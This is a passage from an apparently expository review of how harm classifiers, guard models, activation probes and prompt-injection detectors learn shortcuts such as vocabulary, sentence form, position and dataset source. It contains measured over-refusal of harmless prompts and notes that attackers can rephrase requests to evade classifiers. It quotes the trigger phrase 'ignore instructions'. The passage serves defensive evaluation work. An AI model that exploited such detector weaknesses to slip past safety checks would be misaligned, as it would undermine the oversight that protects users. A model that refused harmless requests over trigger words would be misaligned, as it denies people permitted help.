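The lessons about sourcing also apply to text. If a developer takes harmful prompts from security experts and benign ones from chat logs, each label comes from a different source, as in the early COVID-19 collections. The same calculation applies as for Zech and colleagues' cohorts, with datasets in place of hospitals. The remedy with the best support here is to collect both labels from every source, with a similar proportion of harmful examples in each. The internal score will probably fall, as it did in the balanced pneumonia cohort, but the fall is not a sign of a worse classifier.

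The clean-up studies also give reason to doubt that deleting known giveaways from text, such as a dataset's standard opening phrase, will be enough. Testing on a source left out of training is more informative, but it will not detect a shortcut that the training and test sources share. Matching depends on good records. Badgeley and colleagues could detect the fracture classifier's shortcuts only because the hospital had logged the scanner and the order priority. Developers of text classifiers would need to keep similar records of who or what wrote each example, for what purpose and with what instructions.

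Other findings are harder to apply to text. The lungs occupy a known region of an X-ray, so researchers can hide them. The harm in a request may come from the combination of an ordinary verb, an ordinary noun and an earlier message, so there is often no separate part to remove. Text also has no exact counterpart to contrast and sharpness. A program can fully standardise spacing and character encoding, but standardising phrasing risks changing the meaning. A laboratory test can establish whether a patient has COVID-19 without the X-ray, whereas people or models usually judge harm from the same text that the classifier reads.

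Matched examples are easier to make for text than for X-rays. A writer can change only the part of a request that makes it harmful and keep its length, tone and layout. Badgeley and colleagues could not X-ray the same patient at the same moment without the fracture, so they had to match different people on the information the hospital had recorded. Unlike patients, though, attackers try to evade the classifier, and they can keep rephrasing a request until they find a form that it has learned to treat as benign.

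## Do text classifiers react to words and sentence form instead of harm?

Developers of hate-speech detectors encountered shortcuts in text years before guard models for chatbots existed. Some of these shortcuts came from the people who labelled the posts, and others came from the searches used to collect the posts.

### Dialect and topic in hate-speech data

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the test tweets in African American English that the workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white users. Overall accuracy did not show this problem, because it was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). The workers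 had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them usually agreed with the labels.

The labels were partly at fault. In a separate experiment, workers judged 42.5% of the African American English tweets offensive to someone, compared with 33.1% among workers who had been told about the dialect. This makes dialect harder to deal with than a metal token on an X-ray, because adding benign tweets in the dialect would not help much if the same people labelled them and marked many as offensive.

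In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites Sap and others (2022), who traced some of the bias to annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

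The way a dataset is collected can lead a classifier to associate topic words with abuse. Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so dataset builders often search for words that tend to appear near abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined a popular dataset built this way, in which many tweets were about women as football commentators. Words such as "football" and "commentator" occurred almost only in abusive tweets. The researchers trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive.

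Deleting 25 such words from the dataset lowered the classifier's F1 score only from 80.5 to 74.7. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually positive.) A classifier could also do well by learning how three people wrote, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

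*Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) applied topic-based and near-random sampling to the same large collections of comments, which removed differences between platforms. Abuse was again harder to detect in the topic-based samples, but the gap was smaller than the one between Wiegand and colleagues' datasets. Razo and Kübler, who did not repeat the football test, concluded that where the text comes from can matter more than how it is sampled.

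Careful sampling does not remove the problem either. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) studied four datasets whose creators had avoided collecting by topic. The words that best predicted hate speech still included "people" and, on Twitter, the retweet marker "RT". Reducing reliance on identity terms, such as the names of religious groups, made classifiers fairer but less accurate on other platforms.

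### Activation probes and prompts rewritten as harmless

An activation probe has an advantage over these classifiers because a large language model has already processed the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes use this advantage in seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took each model's last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt and used them to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes.

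Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one collection of benign prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on a held-out fifth of the same data. But each label came from a different collection, as in the early COVID-19 studies, so the probes may have learned only to tell the two collections apart.

The researchers next trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful collections, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The probes wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of the prompts in Dolly, another benign collection. They detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two harmful collections. Probes on the largest models did no better than the rest.

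To test how hard the original task was, Wang and colleagues tried Naive Bayes, a simple method that counts how often each word or short run of words occurs under each label, without representing meaning. Its accuracy on held-out data from the same collections was between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone can therefore nearly separate the collections, although this does not show that the probes used it.

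In a more direct test, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. In their example, a question about making a bomb becomes one about making bread. They then gave the rewritten prompts to probes trained on the originals.

The rewritten prompts are all benign, so the correct answer is always "benign". One Gemma probe had an accuracy of 24.4%, which means it wrongly flagged 75.6% of them. A caption in Wang and colleagues' paper says the probes keep high accuracy on these prompts, which could mislead a reader, but their next experiment makes sense only if "benign" is the correct answer. In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their phrasing and layout but not their harmless meaning. The table gives results for probes whose benign training examples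 came from Alpaca.

| Language model | Source of harmful prompts | Accuracy on original data | Rewritten prompts wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
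| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The prompts were harmless both before and after the paraphrase, so the fall in false alarms must come from their form. Individual words mattered too. The probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

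### What a false alarm on rewritten text proves

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. The false alarms show that the probes depend heavily on something other than harm, but harm may still affect the score.

A classifier can fail the rewriting test almost completely even when its score carries a useful signal of harm. Suppose someone rewrites the harmful prompts from the worked example so that they keep their form but have the content of benign prompts. 95% of the rewritten prompts are still imperatives, so at a threshold of 0.5 the two-cue classifier wrongly flags 95% of them. Its accuracy on them is 5%, lower than that of any probe in the table. But the content cue still shifts its log-odds by 2.20 in one direction or the other, and a random original prompt outscores a random rewritten one with a probability of 0.86. Raising the threshold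 to 0.9 reduces the false alarms from 95% to 9.5%, while recall on the originals falls only from 95% to 85.5%.

Such a signal in the probes could be measured by comparing their scores on the original and rewritten prompts, for instance with an AUROC, but Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold. Their figures still suggest that the replaced words had some effect. The Gemma probe flagged nearly all of the original AdvBench prompts and 75.6% of the rewritten ones, so the replacement changed its classification of roughly a quarter. This experiment cannot show whether the probe responded to harm in those cases or only to trigger words.

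The controls also have gaps. The researchers asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb", which can produce odd sentences unlike anything in the benign training data. They also paraphrased only the rewritten prompts. If paraphrasing by GPT-4o makes any prompt look more like the benign collection, some of the recovery comes from the paraphrasing itself and not from the probe recognising harmless content.

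Wang and colleagues also checked whether their choices of layer, classifier and model caused the failure. They trained probes on the first, middle and last layers and tested them on AdvBench, a dataset not used in training. The middle layer was the best of the three for Gemma and Qwen, and the last layer was the best for Llama, but accuracy never exceeded 46%. On data from the training collections, even the first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate. A model has done little to combine words into meaning by its first layer, so high accuracy on those collections evidently requires very little understanding of the text.

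Replacing the support vector machine with logistic regression or a small neural network made almost no difference on the rewritten prompts, where accuracy stayed between about 23% and 30%. The neural network did somewhat better after the paraphrase, at 90.2% against 82.7%. Probes on base models, which have only learned to predict text, failed about as badly as probes on models further trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Wang and colleagues describe the instruction-trained models as slightly better on unseen data, but their figures show this only for Gemma. The Llama and Qwen base models did slightly better than their instruction-trained versions.

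When the researchers asked three of the language models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in two benign and two harmful collections. This suggests that the models can represent harm and that the probes failed to detect it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers did not ask the models about the rewritten prompts, and a model that reacted to trigger words would also do well on these four ordinary collections.

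They also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the rewritten prompts fell among the harmful ones, so form accounts for much of the variation. Harmful and harmless prompts could still differ along a direction of less variation that the plot leaves out.

Wang and colleagues regard the reliance on surface patterns as inherent to probing. Their evidence fits equally well with the training data being the cause, since every probe learned from harmful and benign prompts that came from different sources. They tested only English prompts and one family of model architectures, and did not train a probe on benign prompts that shared the form of the harmful ones. There is also evidence that the way a probe reads the model matters. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), adding a request to classify the prompt before reading the activations made probes transfer better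 between datasets, even when the labels in the request had no meaning. The paper does not claim that the resulting probes detect harmfulness.

### Keywords in guard models

A guard model reads the whole text and adjusts many more weights than a probe does, so it might avoid these errors. Tasawong and colleagues examined the cues available to WildGuard, a guard model whose makers published its training data. They ranked words by local mutual information:

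LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) is how often word w and label y occur together, and the logarithm measures how much more likely the label becomes when the word is present. Common words therefore rank high even if they are only moderately informative. Suppose half of all prompts are safe. A word that appears in 20% of prompts, 90% of them safe, scores 0.18 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.106. A word that appears in 0.1% of prompts, all of them safe, scores only 0.0007.

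The five entries most strongly linked to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". A language model had generated much of the data, and it tended to write safe prompts as questions and harmful ones as commands. The training data of a real guard model thus had the imbalance that the two-cue example assumed.

To test whether harm-linked words alone could trigger a rejection, the researchers strung together 1 to 100 of them at random. A typical string began "controversial target from against". They counted any rejection as an error because the strings contained no request. The guard models WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard rejected more of these strings as the number of words grew, and rejected them more often than strings of random words. The test isolates the effect of vocabulary, but no real user writes such prompts.

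Evidence from realistic prompts is more mixed. Tasawong and colleagues ran six guard models on six public benchmarks. WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest, where safe prompts contain about the same mix of keywords as in WildGuard's training data. Its precision was 39.9% on ORBench, where safe prompts contain twice as many harm-linked as safe-linked keywords. The researchers attribute the difference to keywords, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the study used only the hard subset of ORBench's safe prompts, and precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains.

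One of their results suggests that WildGuard does more than detect keywords. In the harmful prompts of its training data, safe-linked keywords made up 9.6% of the text on average and harm-linked ones 34.4%. In XSTest's harmful prompts, safe-linked keywords made up 36.2% and harm-linked ones 13.5%. A classifier that relied only on these keywords would have missed most of the XSTest prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them. It must also have used other information, possibly the harm itself or words outside the keyword lists.

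The researchers then tried to reduce the influence of keywords without retraining. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps its vocabulary, and ran WildGuard on the result. They treated its score on the shuffled prompt as an estimate of the keyword effect and subtracted part of it:

adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

In this formula, f is the model's raw score, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of keywords in the prompt. With α at its maximum of 1, correcting for harm-linked keywords raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-linked keywords instead raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 score under any setting was 80.8, compared with 79.6 without correction.

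The result looks more like a change of threshold than an improved ability to tell harmful text from benign text. This is probably because vocabulary carries real information as well as bias. A shuffled request for a weapon still names the weapon, so the subtraction removes some evidence of harm along with the shortcut. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that weakening a shortcut is not enough, and that training has to encourage classifiers to use meaning and intent.

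### Position, trigger words and topic in defences against prompt attacks

Classifiers can rely on different cues to detect prompt injection. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) lists three in the data used to train defences. Attacks often contain phrases, such as "ignore instructions", that are rare in benign examples. In attacks that arrive through web pages or tool results, the malicious text comes late in the input. Security tasks, such as checking a user's permissions, appear more often in attack scenarios than in benign ones.

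In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such cues worsen performance on benign inputs. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune a language model to resist injected instructions, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. They also tested five separate guards that label a prompt as safe or unsafe before the model sees it.

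To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated multiple-choice questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model failed to answer each. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the Llama model with StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. With SecAlign, the figures were 3.5% and 34%.

These Llama results are weaker evidence than they look, because the second question was in a separate field labelled "input". StruQ divides a prompt into an instruction field and a data field, and trains the model not to follow instructions in the data field. A model that ignored the second question may therefore have been behaving as intended, even though the opening instruction had asked for answers to both. The Mistral prompts were not divided this way, and the effect was just as large. Refusals rose from 2.4% to 62.2% with StruQ and from 1.1% to 89.6%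 with SecAlign.

Li and colleagues also counted any response without an identifiable answer as a refusal, so the refusal figures include answers that broke off early or ignored the required format. The paper doesn't make clear whether the undefended models saw the questions in pairs, so comparing positions within one defended model is safer. In a further test with five MMLU questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering at a stable rate, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

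To test the effect of trigger words, the researchers used 113 benign prompts from NotInject, each containing three words common in attacks. They compared false alarms on these prompts with false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, then removed the trigger words and ran the guards again.

| Guard | Ordinary benign prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
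| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first two columns, which reaches 49 percentage points for LakeraGuard. But those columns describe different prompts, so the gap reflects other differences between the collections as well as the trigger words. The last two columns isolate the effect of the trigger words. Removing them eliminated more than half of the false alarms for ProtectAIv2 and most of them for PromptGuard2, but most remained for LakeraGuard, FMOPS and Deepset. Something else about these prompts, perhaps their technical subject matter, caused the remaining false alarms.

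The fine-tuned models were less sensitive when the researchers had them judge the same prompts. Llama with SecAlign wrongly labelled 15.9% of the prompts with trigger words as attacks, and none of the ordinary ones. Mistral with SecAlign made no errors on the prompts with trigger words, so SecAlign does not produce the same shortcut in every model.

The claim about topic has the least support. Li and colleagues argue that the defences overfit to the security-related topics in their training data and do badly on others. Llama's average accuracy on three benchmarks of science, general knowledge and mathematics fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues did not compare these results with accuracy on familiar topics, so the drop could equally reflect general damage from fine-tuning. Five of these six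 averages also match those from the paired-question test, although the paper describes the topic test as using single questions. The drop attributed to topic may therefore be the same position effect that the paired-question test measured.

Li and colleagues suggest that training on benign examples that look like attacks but differ in intent might reduce these errors. They did not train a defence this way, and they note that the effect on detecting real attacks is unknown.

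### Sentiment as a planted cue in misinformation

In all of these studies, researchers had to infer from errors what a classifier had learned. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this in an experiment on misinformation by planting a known cue. It used a language model to rewrite true and false claims in a positive or negative tone. In the training data, the tone matched the label. For example, false claims sounded negative and true ones positive. The test data reversed the pairing.

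A detector built on BERT averaged 78.1% accuracy across 16 datasets under ordinary conditions, but its accuracy fell to 9.1% with the planted cue. A score this far below half means that the detector usually followed the tone and so got the answer wrong. Detectors designed to resist bias scored only 8.9% to 17.0%. Two language models prompted to judge the claims, without any training on the data, lost only 2 and 6 percentage points, but their accuracy was below 60% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

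Wan and colleagues then tested a detector on sentiment classification, a task it had never been trained for. Training on the misinformation data with the planted cue raised its accuracy on two outside datasets of ordinary text by up to 26.7%. This is stronger evidence than a drop in performance, which would show that something was wrong but not what the detector had learned.

The planted association was stronger than any a developer is likely to meet by accident. The team also looked for natural effects by splitting existing datasets so that the link between sentiment and truth differed between training and test data. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, a second detector's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0%. Its accuracy stayed at 100% on one news dataset and rose on another. Classifiers do not always turn an available cue into a shortcut, and the cue's effect depends on what else in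 the data predicts the label.

Having a language model rewrite the text before both training and testing restored some of the lost accuracy. With the planted sentiment cue, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.1% to 14.7% after paraphrasing, to 34.9% after rewriting in a neutral tone and to 40.0% after summarising. These scores are still low, which suggests that traces of the original tone survived. Paraphrasing worked much better when the planted cue was simple or complex vocabulary, raising accuracy from 7.0% to 63.4%. Rewriting slightly lowered accuracy when there was no strong shortcut to remove. When the planted cue was an attempt to imitate writers of different ages, which hardly affected the detectors, all three kinds of rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about two points, perhaps because they altered some of the facts.

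## How can a shortcut be found when the test set shares it?

Wan and colleagues knew which cue to look for because they had planted it. Developers usually don't know which cue to look for, and they won't find it with a test set drawn at random from their own data, because that set contains the same shortcuts as the training data. A larger test set would only give them a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy.

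Some common precautions do not reveal a shortcut that the test set shares. Cross-validation tests on each part of the data in turn after training on the others, but every part comes from the same sources. Keeping near-duplicates together is not enough either. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) put all the paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split, so that no detector could succeed by recognising a reworded training example. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.988, yet it flagged almost a third of one set of harmless prompts. *Gate AI* (2026) lists another check, which is to train on randomly shuffled labels and confirm that performance falls to chance. This can reveal leaks between training and test data, but shuffling breaks the label's link to the shortcut as well as its link to harm, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut passes.

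### Holding out a whole source

A more demanding test leaves one source out of training, as the X-ray studies did with hospitals. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to activation probes that detect attacks on language models. The study combined 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 samples, 47% malicious. The attacks included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections in emails and tool results. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, leaving 17, then held out each dataset in turn, training a logistic-regression probe on the other 16 and testing it on the one held out.

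| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a benign prompt outscored an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets did not reveal this increase, since the AUROC on them was 0.997. For jayavibhav, a collection of injections, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out. For safeguard, another such collection, accuracy hardly changed (97.9% and 96.7%).

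Results on an unseen dataset were hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of tools, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. When Fomin held out a collection of business emails from Enron, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them, possibly because two injection datasets supplied many of the emails left in training, which would have made the email format a sign of attack.

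Shortcuts need not explain all of the drop, because a held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the others lack. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had helped the probe recognise the other. The pooled AUROC also compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. The best threshold varied from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so some pairs of examples may be ranked wrongly only because their scores come from different probes. Pooling was hard to avoid, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one label and have no AUROC of their own. The single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, which averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of labels.

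### Tracing features to a dataset

Fomin then used a sparse autoencoder to look for traces of the source in the activations. This network turns each list of activations into a much longer list of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once, which makes them easier to interpret. A classifier trained on the features identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. As with the hospitals, this shows that the information is available but doesn't show that a harm classifier relies on it.

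To measure reliance, Fomin compared the weight of each feature before and after leaving out each dataset:

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out, and r_j is the feature's retention. For example, if a feature's weight of 2.0 becomes 1.9 without dataset A, 1.8 without B and 0.3 without C, the ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.15. Its retention is the lowest, 0.15, because most of its weight depends on C. If its weight never fell below 1.6, its retention would be at least 0.80. If leaving out a dataset reverses the sign of a weight, the ratio is negative and Fomin sets it to 0.

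Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). The share depends on the cut-off, and for Llama it ranged from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on benign prompts, so a developer who checked only that difference would have mistaken them for good features.

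A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Nearly all of the attempts to extract a password came from one dataset, Mosscap. A feature that correctly detects such attempts would therefore lose most of its weight without Mosscap, but so would a feature that detects the fixed opening instruction in all of Mosscap's prompts. Retention cannot distinguish between these two features, and Mosscap contributed six of the listed shortcuts, more than any other dataset.

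Setting Llama's 14 shortcut features to zero lowered the average AUROC on held-out datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the listed shortcuts cause the gap.

The study also tried seven standard corrections, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Correction | Change on held-out datasets, in percentage points |
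|---|---|
| Training the network so that a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two labels | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
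| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the seven corrections came close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not search all possible settings. The averages also hide large gains and losses. Removing the 16 directions improved results on LLMail, a collection of injected emails, by 21.4 points and worsened those on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about attacks, as DeGrave and colleagues' warning about X-ray datasets would suggest. All seven corrections reused the existing examples and added no benign ones to the sources that had supplied only attacks.

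### Testing a finished detector on new material

A company that downloads a finished detector cannot retrain it with one of its data sources left out, but it can test the detector on data from elsewhere. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors this way, using two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, so every output was certain to be benign. Liu then inserted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it had changed.

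The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in an older benchmark, BIPIA, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, with its threshold set each time to flag 1% of benign inputs. All the detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order). At its default threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's benign outputs, including a routine confirmation that a password had been updated.

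Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu hid InjecAgent's instructions in product names in τ-bench, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on the words of an attack did not help PIGuard detect them in a different form. Searching the training data is therefore a useful addition to a test on new material, but most developers do not publish enough data for this.

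### Baselines that cannot see the content

Another approach tests the dataset instead of the classifier. It uses a content-free baseline, a simple classifier that receives only information with no bearing on harm, such as an example's length or file size. If the baseline predicts the labels well, the dataset contains a shortcut.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) describes a shortcut in MSSBench, which tests whether a model can judge if a request is safe in the situation shown in a photograph. In the benchmark's chat section, the photographs in unsafe cases tend to be larger. A rule that calls a case unsafe whenever the longest side of its image exceeds 640 pixels was right for 82.3% of 1,200 cases. Of the seven commercial models tested, only Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better, at 88.4%.

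The commercial models evidently did not depend on image size, although a classifier trained on MSSBench could easily have learned the size rule. Barrios and Barrios also built a corrected set of 88 pairs, on which the size rule does no better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0% on the corrected set. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% on both the original and corrected sets, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 79.2% on the original and 79.5% on the corrected set. Other properties of the image files still predict the label in the corrected set, with an AUROC of 0.60.

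For text, *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 27 features that ignore which words appear. They include the lengths of words, sentences and documents, and the frequency of punctuation, digits, capitals and line breaks. A logistic regression on all 27 indicates whether there is a shortcut, and testing them one at a time indicates which features it involves. Researchers could compute the same features for harmful and benign prompts.

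The result depends on which features the baseline uses. In two collections of scientific abstracts from that study, four formatting features did little better than chance (0.52 to 0.55), while word frequencies separated the classes almost perfectly. A developer who checked only the formatting would have missed this separation. But word frequencies reflect content, so a baseline that succeeds with them is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

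A baseline can also be given information that a deployed classifier doesn't have. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) reports a score of 0.9946 (F1 averaged over the classes) for a classifier given only records of how a dataset had been constructed, such as the source, the origin of the label and the template. These details become a shortcut for a deployed classifier only if they leave traces in the text. They probably did here, since a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs still scored above 0.92.

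### Controls matched to each positive

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) combined a content-free baseline with harmless controls built to match each attack. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an AI model that reads screenshots to operate websites. The model replayed 80 recorded tasks, and the researchers inserted a malicious instruction at one step of each. The instruction was a banner on the screenshot in one version, hidden in the page's underlying text in another, and in the output of a tool in the third. For each version, they trained a probe on the model's activations in 48 tasks and tested it on 20 others.

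The probe for banners had an AUROC of 0.998. But the clean screenshots had no added banner, so the probe might have scored this well by detecting any text in a coloured box. To test this, the researchers drew three harmless substitutes on the same screenshots, with the same position, size and colour as the banners, and scored them with the same probe.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against it | 95% confidence interval for that comparison |
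|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 | 0.327 to 0.647 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 | 0.585 to 0.867 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 | 0.970 to 1.000 |

The probe scored scrambled banners about the same as attacks, so its headline AUROC is not evidence that it responded to the instruction's meaning. It scored an empty box much lower, so it was responding to more than the box. The scrambled banners kept the attack's letters, capitals and punctuation, so the probe may have been reacting to typography, such as the capitals in "URGENT". Meaning may also have affected the scores, since the malicious banner scored higher than the harmless instruction in 18 of 20 pairs. But the test used only five harmless instructions, and quirks in their wording could explain the difference.

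The AUROC of 0.489 is imprecise because the test set is small. If a probe cannot separate two groups of m and n examples at all, the standard error of its AUROC is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). For 20 malicious and 20 scrambled banners this is 0.092, so about 95% of such experiments would give a result between 0.32 and 0.68. The observed value fits a probe that cannot tell the two apart, but its confidence interval is also compatible with a moderate ability to do so. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 either way would take about 260 examples of each kind. The interval also ignores variation from retraining the probe. Li and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark and added these controls after seeing the 0.998, so they present the analysis as exploratory.

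A looser control had missed the shortcut. The original plan included harmless banners, such as a maintenance notice, in the same positions as the attacks but with different colours, lengths and writing styles. The probe separated these from clean steps with an AUROC of only 0.537, which suggested that it ignored harmless banners. For harmless instructions in the attack's colour and font, the AUROC was 0.993. A control that differs from the attacks in an important feature can therefore hide the shortcut it was meant to reveal, and a matched distractor with the same flaw would leave that shortcut available in training.

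For attacks in the page text and in tool output, the probes had AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A baseline using four numbers scored 1.000 on both. The numbers were the step's position in the task, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. The last guarantees a perfect score because inserting an instruction makes a prompt longer, so the difference is positive for every attacked prompt and zero for every clean one.

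This baseline shows that a high score on this test does not require any understanding of the attack. It could not serve as a detector, because in use there is no clean version to compare with. It also does not show that the probes relied on length, since they did much worse than the baseline and were never given the difference in length. Comparing the attack with harmless insertions of roughly the same length reveals more about the probes themselves. The AUROCs were 0.355 and 0.362, so the probes usually scored the harmless text higher than the attack.

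### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Controls like these require access to the original attacks. A benign stress test needs only a fixed set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so anyone can run it on any classifier. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. They fall into ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions and historical events. The researchers then made small edits to create 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person.

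The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that never refuses would score perfectly on the safe ones. An early Mistral model fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals of safe prompts to oversensitivity to particular words. Researchers now also use the same prompts to test guard models. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a guard called LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 9.05% of the safe prompts and missed 3.30% of the unsafe ones.

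Every prompt in XSTest is a single English question, so the test is good for measuring sensitivity to words but poor for measuring sensitivity to sentence form. A guard that treated question marks as a sign of safety, as WildGuard's training data would encourage, would classify XSTest's safe prompts correctly more often, and the shortcut could appear only as missed attacks. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing their test does not establish a general strength, although failing it does reveal a weakness.

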